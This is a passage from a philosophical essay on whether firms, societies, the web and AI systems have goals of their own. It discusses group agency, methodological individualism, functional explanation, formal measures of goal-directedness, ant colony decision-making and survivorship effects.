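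List takes group agents literally mainly because social scientists can't do without them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union in the same way. If an explanation requires a property, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that the property is real. This argument depends on how good the explanations are. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that treating each government as a single actor leaves out much of the Cuban missile crisis, such as the routines of the armed forces and the bargaining among President Kennedy's advisers. Treating the same state as an agent may therefore be indispensable for some purposes and misleading for others.

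A group agent also need not aim to survive, and can even aim to close. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation set up by the businessman Chuck Feeney, decided to give away all its money and closed in 2020 after spending about $8 billion. Even if companies have aims, the systems-centric view therefore needs a further argument to show that they act for their own survival and growth.

List extends the theory to AI systems, which he thinks can also be agents distinct from the people who build and run them. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which people and procedures, rather than electronics, serve as the hardware. A group agent can also include both humans and AI systems. The programme for the University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) includes a talk on whether such a group could deserve blame.

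### Plans under rules

Individualists think that the plans of a group's members, and the rules they follow, already explain what a group agent is supposed to explain. Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University, has worked out this position in detail. When two friends say "we painted the house", he takes them to mean that each of them contributed to painting it, so the only agents are the two friends and "we" does not name a third.

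Ludwig extends the analysis to institutions. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's second book on the subject, Bratman explains that Ludwig aims to show the continuities between people who paint a house together and the mobs, corporations and states that we talk about as single agents. Much of Ludwig's explanation relies on authority. For example, a director who signs a lease acts as a proxy, because other people accept an arrangement in which her signature counts as the company's.

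The three directors are a good test of this reply. Suppose the charity follows its votes on *p* and *q* and takes up the disease. If "the charity aims to fight the disease" meant that most of the directors thought it should, the sentence would be false. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich used the discursive dilemma as a counterexample to Ludwig's analysis. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), Ludwig answered that the objection works only against a simplified version of his analysis.

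An individualist can explain the case. B thinks the project is a mistake, but she, like A and C, plans to do whatever the votes on *p* and *q* require. These plans and the votes are enough to explain why B signs the first grant. The same explanation works for the worker-owned company. None of the owners thinks that the pay sacrifice is right, but each goes along with it because they have all agreed to abide by the procedure. The dilemma refutes the simple idea that a group's view is whatever most of its members think, but not Ludwig's account, because he can include the procedure in the members' plans.

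List and Pettit could point out that B now has to consider both what she thinks about the disease and what the charity should think, given what it has already accepted. If a donor challenges the grant, she has to defend it from the charity's premises, not her own. People do reason differently in this way when they act for an organisation. But B can reason about the charity's commitments without the charity itself reasoning, just as a lawyer can argue a client's case without believing it.

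Large companies are harder for the individualist to explain. Most employees have never read the company's strategy, so it is hard to claim that they share a plan to carry it out. Ludwig can say instead that each has a smaller plan. A clerk plans to do her job for her wages, her manager plans to meet a target, and the directors plan the rest. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation very long. A supplier who wants to know whether the company will renew an order does better to ask what the company is trying to do.

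Whether this supports List depends on how strictly he uses the word "indispensable". Talk of the company's aims is useful to the supplier, who may have no practical alternative. But an investigator with enough time and access could replace it with an account of who decided what, under which rules, as the history of the polio foundation does for O'Connor and Glasser. If "indispensable" means that no such account could explain what happened, the company fails the test. Many companies pass if it means only that nobody could realistically write such an account for every large company, but the result then depends partly on what observers are able to do.

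Philosophers still disagree about this. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how human cooperation evolved. Such research might explain how people come to share plans, which Ludwig's account needs. But it would not settle whether a board that follows its procedures has an aim of its own, since both sides agree that the board consists of people who cooperate.

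## The case that only individuals have purposes

Ludwig's account of group action belongs to a tradition that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber observed that people talk about states, companies and foundations as if they were persons with plans of their own. He accepted this way of speaking but thought sociologists should trace what these bodies do back to the acts of individuals. This rule is called methodological individualism, a name that comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

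Weber's reason was that only individuals act on motives that an observer can understand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, a cough is mere behaviour, but apologising for it is an action. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to prices. A researcher may find that wheat costs more after an early frost, but will not understand why without knowing that the frost spoils part of the harvest and buyers then compete for the rest.

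J. W. N. Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, called explanations of social phenomena in terms of individuals "rock-bottom" and others "half-way". One of his examples of a half-way explanation related inflation to unemployment. He admitted that half-way explanations could be true, which makes it hard to see why social scientists must always look for rock-bottom ones.

Lukes (1968), in *Methodological individualism reconsidered*, accepts that society consists of people, and that institutions consist of people plus rules and roles, but rejects methodological individualism. If we explain a woman's visit to a bank by saying that she is cashing a cheque, we mention only one person, but nobody could cash a cheque without banks and the rules that govern them.

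Weber's followers can accept this. Thomas Hobbes, not Weber, proposed considering men as if they had sprung up like mushrooms, with no ties to one another. Weber required only that individuals do the acting, and the woman can think about the bank even if the bank doesn't think. The strongest form of scepticism about collective goals therefore holds that institutions are real and affect what people do, but that only people have purposes. It doesn't depend on Watkins's rule about explanation.

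### Money that nobody invented

The sceptic needs to show how something useful can arise without a purpose behind it. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics, asked why everyone in a country should be ready to give up goods for "little metal disks apparently useless as such". He answered that some goods are more "saleable" than others, meaning that their owners can more easily dispose of them at the going price whenever they like.

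Suppose a smith has knives and wants wheat. Only one wheat seller in twenty wants a knife, but one in four will take salt. The smith would have to ask about twenty sellers if he offered knives, and about four if he offered salt. He therefore accepts salt for his knives even when he has enough salt at home. That makes him one more person who accepts salt, so the next trader has a slightly better reason to do the same. Eventually nearly everyone takes it, and salt has become money, even though the smith only wanted wheat.

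Menger thought that precious metals became money because they were by far the most saleable goods, and that the state had not created money. This history is doubtful. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey pointed out in 1985 that nobody had ever described an economy based purely on barter, and David Graeber argued in *Debt* (2011) that credit came first and that states did much to spread coins. Menger's account still shows that money could arise without anyone intending it, so we can't infer a purpose from its usefulness alone.

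Edge's *The Origin of Money* makes a related complaint about economics textbooks, which typically list the drawbacks of barter and then explain how money overcomes them. This tells students why money is convenient, but not how it started.

### Elster's five conditions

A functional explanation accounts for something by its beneficial effects. Marxists often used such explanations, saying for example that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed people because it holds wages down. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who studied Marx, objected in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that these explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

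An employer may have no reason to do what would benefit employers as a class. Suppose hiring one more worker would earn a firm $20 a week but raise wages enough to cost each of 1,000 firms 10 cents a week. Employers as a whole would lose $80 a week, but the firm would gain $19.90, so it would hire her. Unemployment may still benefit employers as a class, but that doesn't explain why it continues.

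In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster set out five conditions that must hold for an effect Y on a group Z to explain an institution X. In the claim that the web spreads attention-holding services because it needs users, X is services such as endless feeds, Y is people's continued use of the web, and Z is the web.

| Condition | Applied to the web | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Y is an effect of X | Endless feeds keep people online | Probably |
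| Y benefits Z | People use the web more | Disputed |
| The people who produce X do not intend Y | Designers want to keep people on their own service, not on the web in general | Mostly |
| The members of Z do not recognise Y, or do not see that X causes it | Users know that feeds hold their attention, but few consider how this affects the web | Partly |
| Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z | Firms keep their feeds because they earn money from advertising | Not shown |

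The third and fourth conditions rule out cases that people's own aims already explain. If designers built feeds to keep the web busy, we would not need to suppose that the web has a purpose of its own.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. According to *What Functions Explain*, a thing can have a function only if some system can be said to have a good. A plant can flourish or wither, so it makes sense to ask what is good for it. It is less clear what would be good for the web. People who spend six hours a day inside one app and never follow a link use the internet a great deal, but the web, as a body of linked documents, may be worse off.

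Systems-centric claims usually fail to meet the fifth condition. We can test this by looking at cases where a firm's interests differ from the web's. For years Instagram did not let people put working links in the captions of ordinary posts. Links would have sent readers to the rest of the web, but the company had more to gain by keeping them on Instagram. If the web's need for users sustained these services, we would expect some pressure to allow links. The firm's income explains both the feed and the lack of working links.

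Elster thought the fifth condition could be met. He accepted that competition among firms can work like natural selection, so a firm may last because of a profitable habit that nobody adopted for profit. Claiming that selection also creates the required feedback loop for whole institutions and networks would need separate evidence.

### Cohen's reply

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much too soon. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he had argued that Marx's theory makes sense only as a set of functional explanations. Such explanations account for a thing by the fact, already true beforehand, that it would have a certain effect, so they don't require a later benefit to cause something earlier.

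University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar notes, quotes Cohen's example of a giraffe. Someone can correctly say that a species of giraffe developed a long neck because it helped the animals to feed, without being able to explain how its usefulness led to its development. Naturalists could have had good grounds for saying this before Darwin provided the explanation. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, says that Cohen and Elster agreed on the importance of basing historical change in the rational behaviour of individuals. They disagreed about whether one must understand the mechanism before claiming to have explained an event.

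Cohen wanted researchers to compare parallel cases to see whether a feature appears only where it would be useful. This is fair, but the comparison has to rule out other causes. The University of Wisconsin notes discuss a cereal advertisement that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Even if breakfast helps them, this explains only their marks. A functional explanation of why they eat breakfast would need the good marks to keep them eating it. Richer parents might also be more likely both to provide breakfast and to help with homework, which would produce the same pattern even if marks had no effect on breakfast.

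Cohen's standard is fairer to the claim about the web, because it doesn't require anyone to find the loop first. To meet it, services that hold attention would have to spread where a network was short of users, whether or not anyone earned money from them. A few familiar cases suggest otherwise. Wikipedia depends on readers and volunteer editors, but it sells no advertising and makes little effort to keep people scrolling. Slot machines held players' attention with unpredictable rewards long before the web existed. These techniques seem to appear where they make money, though a proper test would need many more cases.

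### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Many people skip these comparisons and infer a system's purpose directly from its results. They often quote the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer thought it pointless to say that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In *Systems*, Dash (2024) recommends starting by assuming that an institution's results are exactly what it was designed to produce, so that "the machine is never broken".

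In April 2025, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten attacked the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does with a list of absurd examples. By its logic, he wrote, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure as many people as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (Assistant Village Idiot, 2025) quotes his complaint that people use the maxim selectively. They cite it to argue that the police must exist to tolerate crime because they solve few crimes, but nobody cites it to prove that airlines exist to fly passengers.

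Alexander reports his readers' defences of the maxim in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title abbreviates the maxim). The most popular was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that we should consider this, but said the maxim presents it as the only possible explanation. Reform may be too expensive, or the people who want it may disagree about what to do.

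Another reader suggested that side effects count as part of the purpose if the people in charge knew about them and went ahead anyway. Alexander replied that this isn't what "purpose" means. He is right, because New York's transit agency has been buying electric buses, which would make no sense if exhaust were part of the purpose. People who knowingly accept a side effect aren't aiming at it, although they may still be responsible for the harm.

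A third and more useful defence, from a comment included in Astral Codex Ten, is that a system never has only one purpose and that its purposes often conflict. Another reader points out that a grocer may stock less tasty fruit because it survives the journey and still sells. This fits the individualist's view well, because the grower, the haulier and the grocer each have aims, and the bland tomato results from all of them even though it is nobody's ideal. Beer's maxim is good advice if it leads an investigator to find out what these people want, but it fails as a definition of purpose.

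### One record, many purposes

The same behaviour can fit many purposes. Until 1955, everything the polio foundation did was consistent with an aim to defeat polio and with an aim to keep itself going, because raising money and recruiting volunteers served both. Once the vaccine worked, the two aims could be told apart, since an organisation that aimed only to defeat polio could have closed.

Even then, the foundation's survival didn't show whether the purpose was its own or O'Connor's. Historians can consult what O'Connor and Glasser said and wrote at the time, but there is no comparable testimony from the web itself.

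This advantage is only one of degree, since people also lie about their motives and misunderstand them. Some of their behaviour also has little to do with any aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stepparents, who are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Few of these killings are planned, so the adults' intentions don't explain the difference. The sceptic can accept this too, because the claim that only individuals have purposes doesn't imply that purposes explain everything individuals do.

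Taken literally, Beer's maxim makes the problem worse. We could say that the foundation's purpose was to do exactly what it did, in that order. But we could have said the same whatever it had done, so this doesn't help anyone predict what the foundation will do next. Formal measures of goal-directedness are one attempt to do better.

### Taking an abstraction for a thing

Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing that acts. Hayek worried that terms such as "the inflation rate" encourage this. Shoppers and employers mostly respond to the particular prices they face, and the rate summarises the result of millions of their decisions. Someone who forgets this may say that inflation pushed prices up, although inflation is only the rise in prices. Hayek feared that such language also makes governments overconfident, because an economy looks easier to steer when it seems to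 consist of a few large quantities.

A simple way to check for reification is to replace the abstract noun with the people involved. "The market punished the company" can be rewritten as "investors sold their shares" without losing any meaning. Haff's claim that the technosphere demands energy can likewise be rewritten as a claim that people want heating, transport and cheap goods, and that others make a living by supplying them.

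However, the charge of reification is easy to overuse. A company is more than a summary like an inflation rate, since it can own a factory and go bankrupt. Successfully translating a claim about a collective purpose into claims about individuals shows that we can do without the collective purpose in that case, but not that every such purpose is imaginary.

### Patterns that outlast their members

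Émile Durkheim, a French contemporary of Weber's, took the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, he looked for the cause of a social fact in earlier social facts rather than in individual minds. In *Suicide* (1897) he noted that a country's suicide rate often changed little from year to year, although different people died each year.

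An individualist can reply that similar circumstances produce similar numbers. But in saying this, the individualist concedes that it may not matter who the individuals are or what they are thinking. Violent crime in the United States, for example, fell sharply in the 1990s. If researchers showed that it fell because there were fewer young men, they would have made a real discovery without learning any offender's motives.

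Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that some regularities need this kind of explanation. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies don't go to war with one another. Countless combinations of voters, ministers and parties can make a country a democracy, and the hypothesis is supposed to hold for all of them. An account of one government's motives would therefore miss what the cases have in common. The sceptic can accept all this, because even if democracies never fought each other, that wouldn't show that democracy has peace as a goal.

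The sceptic can also explain how some patterns outlast their members. Hayek described how a path forms in a wood. The first walker picks the easiest way through and tramples it slightly, which makes it easier for the next. A century later the path may still be there, because each walker finds the ground as earlier walkers left it.

People can pass on habits in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961), people in a dark room judged how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but it appeared to move in the dark. Accomplices of the researchers gave greatly exaggerated answers, and then newcomers replaced them one at a time. The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last accomplice had left, but it shrank until people gave much the same answers as they would have given alone. The group's later members had passed on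 a belief that none of them had started, but nothing in the group restored it as it faded.

An individualist would find it harder to explain a pattern that returns after someone disrupts it. Suppose an organisation has replaced all its staff, the new people work there for different reasons, and it still returns to the same state whenever someone changes it. The individualist would have to find something that leads each new group to undo the same changes, perhaps a rule they all learn or a pay scheme that rewards them all for the same result. If somebody wrote the rule for this purpose, the purpose is still a person's. But if nobody intended the correction and no member wanted it, the individualist could deny that the organisation had a goal only by insisting that a goal must be something somebody has in mind.

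## How to tell whether a system has a goal

An organisation that kept returning to a state none of its members wanted would be good evidence for a collective goal, but someone would first have to know how to recognise a goal. In 1890, the American psychologist William James suggested testing whether something tries another route when its usual one is blocked. Iron filings move towards a magnet, much as Romeo goes towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall keeps Romeo from Juliet, he looks for a way over it. By this test, Romeo has a goal and the filings have only a tendency.

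Much of the evidence that collective systems have goals, such as the growth of the technosphere, comes from cases where the system met no obstacle. We can't tell from these cases what the system would do if it met one.

### Prediction and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's material. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the time set on its dial. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's moves by tracing its currents, by reading its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and looking for its best move.

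The intentional stance doesn't help explain the motion of a thrown stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg point out in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already explain.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains when a belief or goal is real by comparing it to a pattern in a picture of 900 dots. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, apart from a few misprints, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, even if that description isn't the shortest possible and nobody has found it.

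Treating a system as having a goal can greatly reduce the work needed to predict it. Gliders in the Game of Life have no goals, but the same grid could hold a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew only the rule for the cells would have to follow trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the computer's next move, while someone who recognised that it was playing chess could work out a likely move in their head. That prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might wreck the computer.

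Dennett also accepts that two different patterns in the same data can both be real. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both make money. Similarly, one forecaster might predict energy use from prices and incomes, and another from the technosphere's appetite for energy. If both beat chance, the appetite would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and the economic explanation could still be correct.

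But the second forecaster must predict better than chance. Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology, only by selling it. Haff's rules haven't passed this test, because they don't predict behaviour.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that we should attribute a goal to a system only when the goal gives a single explanation for events that otherwise have little in common. A dog that whines, scratches at the door and fetches its lead does three different things, and its wish to go out explains them all. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it switches on for the same reason every time, when its sensor cools.

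### Ten choices out of ten

An example shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and has to turn left or right. Before each trial, a researcher tosses a coin to decide where to put a charger, then hangs a lamp above the charger. The robot reaches the charger in all ten trials.

If the robot turned at random, the probability of this result would be 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If it was seeking the charger and made a mistake one time in ten, the probability would be 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.349. An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the charger-seeking explanation a probability of

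0.349 / (0.349 + 0.001) ≈ 0.997

A reactive rule, in which the robot simply turns towards light but makes a mistake one time in ten, predicts the result exactly as well as the goal does. The evidence for a goal looks conclusive only when the alternative is random turning, which predicts the result poorly.

| Explanation | Probability of ten out of ten | Verdict with two explanations | Verdict with three |
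|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Seeks the charger | 0.349 | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| Turns towards light | 0.349 | Not considered | 0.499 |

Another thousand trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two leading explanations make the same prediction every time. To tell them apart, the researcher has to hang the lamp over the wrong turning. If the robot still reaches the charger ten times out of ten, the probability of that result is 0.349 under the goal explanation, as before, and one in ten billion under the reactive rule.

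A sceptic can't always explain away an apparent goal by making up a rule to fit the result. The list "left, left, right" and so on might match all ten turns, but there are 1,024 such lists. For an observer with no reason to favour any of them beforehand, the lists together predict the result no better than chance. A reactive rule is a serious alternative to a goal only if it is simple enough to consider before seeing the result.

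### Agents, devices and mice

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a general method. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs best explains its behaviour, and an agent if the best explanation is a goal that it pursues, perhaps imperfectly. They give the two kinds of explanation equal starting probabilities and use Bayes' rule to compare how well each fits the behaviour.

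One test of the method used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predicted each move using only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent models could treat any of the balloons as the triangle's goal. Each set of models was scored on how badly it predicted the path, so lower scores are better.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent side scored 11.31 and the device side 18.16. Lower scores are better, so this gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle followed the walls, the device side scored 20.09 and the agent side 45.55. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts that path very well, without assuming that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The agent side was also at a disadvantage, because the method compares only the explanations that the researchers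 put into it, and avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals they included.

Another path headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. Agent models with a fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device models' 64.49 (lower is better), but agent models that allowed occasional switches scored 30.30. An organisation's goal may also change. The polio foundation's record fits both an agent that changed its goal in the 1950s and one whose goal was always to survive.

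*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, relies on experiments instead of observation alone. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, which is close to James's test. Suppose we rewire the robot so that steering left takes it right. If it learns to steer the other way and reaches the charger again, it meets the definition.

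Whether a system passes the test can depend on where we draw its boundary. If we connect a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it will keep turning the cooler on in a cold room, so it fails the test. But a thermostat together with an engineer who notices the problem and rewires it would pass. A system can therefore seem to have a goal because a person inside its boundary has one.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise other problems with this definition. To apply it, a researcher must first label some variables as the mechanisms behind others, and the same situation can count as containing an agent under one labelling but not under another. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

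Their own measure is a matter of degree. It asks how much better than chance we could predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying, with more or less skill, to maximise some utility, which is a number for how good each outcome is. Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is an 80 per cent chance that it goes towards the cheese, and its average log probability is

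0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin toss would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, since its choices are just as predictable.

Like Dennett's standard for patterns, this measure shows only whether a goal predicts behavior better than assuming no pattern at all. It doesn't compare the goal with a reactive rule, so in the original trials, a robot that always followed the lamp would get the highest possible score for seeking the charger. Orseau and colleagues' method would treat the reactive rule as a rival explanation.

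In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target that a simulated agent had to reach. The agent's score on the measure for that target fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Hitting an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. Continuing to exist for another year is a very easy target for world society, since almost anything people are likely to do will leave some society in place.

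They also prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. Suppose a charity could affect a disease only through the money it raised. Even if its directors sincerely wanted a cure, the charity would score at least as high for raising money as for curing the disease. A high score for growth or survival therefore can't show that a system values these for their own sake.

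The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is Beer's maxim in mathematical form. The researcher also needs to be able to test alternative behaviors in the same environment, because a record of what the system did is not enough.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects both to this measure and to attempts to find goals in a system's internal states. It concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", and suggests simulating many interacting agents to see how goal-directed behaviour emerges. The paper is right that the observer chooses the outcomes and the rival explanations, but once those are fixed, the observer can't choose the result. For example, an observer who moves the lamp and sees the robot follow it can no longer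 believe that the robot was seeking the charger.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and that researchers should examine the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. This is often easier for a company than for an animal, because an investigator can look for a written target, a report that compares it with the results, and a decision to close the gap. If none of these exist, the company may still keep some quantity steady, but it is less likely to have a represented aim.

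Researchers have begun to grade AI systems in a similar way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol for testing whether a system keeps the same goal when its instructions are ambiguous or when somebody tries to divert it. Purely reactive behaviour gets the lowest grade.

### What ant colonies prefer

Biologists have compared the choices of a collective with those of its members. *Temnothorax* ants live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and often have to move. As *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* explains, scouts search for a new nest, and a scout that finds a suitable one leads a nestmate there. The nestmate inspects it and may recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better nests. Once enough ants have gathered in one nest, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

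Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether an unattractive third nest, or decoy, changed the preferences of isolated ants and whole colonies facing a difficult choice between two nests. Suppose one nest is darker and the other has a smaller entrance, and ants like both features. A decoy as dark as the first nest but with an even larger entrance can make the first nest look good by comparison. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that honeybees and hummingbirds make this kind of mistake when choosing between sources of nectar.

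An animal that gave each nest a fixed value would ignore the decoy, because the decoy doesn't change the other two nests. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on the decoy, while the colonies kept theirs. In this experiment, the colony was therefore easier to describe as an agent with stable preferences than a single ant was.

Colonies also cope better than lone ants with a large number of options, a problem that Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) discuss as "choice overload" in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. Lone ants choose much worse among four good and four poor nests than between one good and one poor nest, but colonies do equally well in both cases. A lone ant has to visit many of the nests itself, whereas each ant in a colony visits only a few.

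The colony can be consistent without any ant comparing nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reproduces colonies' behavior with a model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching.

Suppose ten ants each have a different standard, from 1 to 10, and accept any nest that meets it. Six ants will accept a nest of quality 6, and four will accept one of quality 4. Adding a decoy of quality 2, which two ants would accept, would not change the support for the other nests. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) found that workers of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, have varied standards like these.

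The colony can still have a goal even though each ant follows this reactive rule. To predict where the colony will go from the rule, we would have to follow every ant and add up their responses. If we instead treat reaching the better nest as the colony's goal, we can predict the move directly. A reactive rule for the parts can explain how the whole pursues a goal. It replaces the goal only if it also describes the whole more simply, as it did for the robot and the lamp.

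This evidence has limits. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that single ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) say that ant colonies resist irrational choices only "in some situations". They argue that any group that decides by positive feedback, such as recruits bringing in more recruits, will seem irrational under some conditions.

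Stable preferences are also not enough to give a system a goal. A balance scale tips towards the heavier of two apples whatever else is on the table, but it has no goal. Better evidence that a colony has a goal is that it finds a new nest after losing the old one, whichever scouts find the new site.

### Firms, societies and the web

Ant colonies are an unusually good case. The computer scientist James Marshall told Inside Science that individual bees and ants have the same interests as their group. Company directors often don't, and a vote can make their joint views less consistent than their separate ones, as it did for the charity's three directors. Researchers can also keep many colonies, tell which ants belong to each, and give them all the same choice. These conditions get harder to meet as the collective gets larger:

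| System | Where is the boundary? | How many can we compare? | What can researchers change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | Fairly clear | As many as the laboratory can keep | Nests, decoys, numbers of ants |
| Firm | Clear in law, less clear with contractors and franchises | Millions | Some choices and incentives, if managers agree |
| National society | Disputed: migrants, trade and media cross borders | About 200, which copy one another | Very little, though laws and disasters change things |
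| The web | No agreed one | One | Small parts of it |

Researchers could run a decoy test on firms by asking the boards of a hundred companies to choose between two factory sites, and showing half the boards a third, clearly worse site. This would show whether boards have stable preferences, but it wouldn't show that companies seek to survive.

To test whether a company has a goal of surviving, researchers would need cases in which its continued existence conflicts with what its people want. Managers usually want to keep their jobs, so self-interest could lead them to act just as they would if the company had its own drive to survive. Some companies promise executives a large payment if a buyer takes the company over. This payment should weaken executives' resistance to a takeover if they resist to protect their incomes, but should make little difference if the company has its own goal of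 staying independent, which directs whoever runs it. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that companies already open to a sale are more likely to offer such payments.

Researchers studying a whole society would have to rely mostly on changes that nobody made as an experiment. Comparing countries is difficult because they influence one another. If fifty governments respond to a crisis in the same way, some may have copied others, so their responses can't be counted as fifty independent pieces of evidence. If only global society counts as an organism, as Heylighen holds, there is nothing to compare it with.

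We can run some tests on a single example, such as disturbing one thermostat many times. But with only one example, it is hard to test whether a system has a goal of surviving. If we chose to study the web because it still exists, we were certain to find that it had survived whether or not it has that goal, so its survival isn't evidence either way. To learn something from survival, we would also have to study networks that failed, such as the French Minitel system, which closed in 2012.

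Deciding what counts as part of the system is a deeper problem. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. The web mostly doesn't repair itself if we count only its documents and servers. It does if we also count the people who maintain it, but their own aims may explain the repairs, as the engineer's aim explained the rewired thermostat.

The web might still have a goal, since people and machines together might keep some state steady that nobody was aiming at. But a defender of the systems-centric view would have to name that state and draw the system's boundary before looking at the results. Otherwise they could keep changing the boundary until it contained something that seemed to have a goal.

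Nobody can disturb the whole web to see whether it finds another way to the same result, but governments sometimes disturb part of it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut nearly the whole country off from the internet for about five days. Some people got round the block by dialling foreign providers over telephone lines, and most connections returned when the government allowed them. We can predict all of this from Egyptians' wish to reach one another and the outside world, without assuming that the web has a goal of its own.

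Smaller online communities would be easier to test. Thousands of forums exist, their software records who belongs and what they do, and moderators could agree to an experiment. Researchers could choose a feature that members don't aim at or care about, such as the share of posts that come from newcomers, and change it in half the forums. If it returned to its old level in different ways in different forums, and no simple habit of the members explained this, those forums would have a control goal of their own.

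## Whether selection makes institutions and networks seek survival and growth

Even if online forums did restore some level of newcomers that no member cared about, we would still need to explain where that goal came from. For living things, the usual explanation is natural selection. Hearts came to pump blood without a designer because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. People who think that institutions seek survival often make a similar argument. Systems that act in ways that help keep them going outlast those that don't, so after long enough, nearly all the systems we can see will behave as if they wanted to survive.

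The first steps of this argument are plainly true, but the words "as if" may cover too many cases. A system can look as if it wanted to survive when it was only lucky or was sturdy from the start.

### What a filter does on its own

Suppose 1,000 organisations start in the same year. Half are fragile and have a 10 per cent chance of closing each year. The other half are more durable because they own their buildings, and have a 2 per cent chance. Nobody copies them, none of them changes, and nobody in them cares whether they last. After *t* years, we would expect 500 × 0.9ᵗ of the fragile ones and 500 × 0.98ᵗ of the durable ones to remain.

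| Year | Fragile | Durable | Durable share | Share that will close in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 174 | 409 | 70% | 4.4% |
| 25 | 36 | 302 | 89% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 3 | 182 | 99% | 2.1% |

By year 50, nearly 99 per cent of the surviving organisations are the durable kind, although none of them had any goals. The overall closure rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but no individual organisation is safer than when it started. Someone who first saw these organisations in year 50 might well conclude, wrongly, that they had learned to survive.

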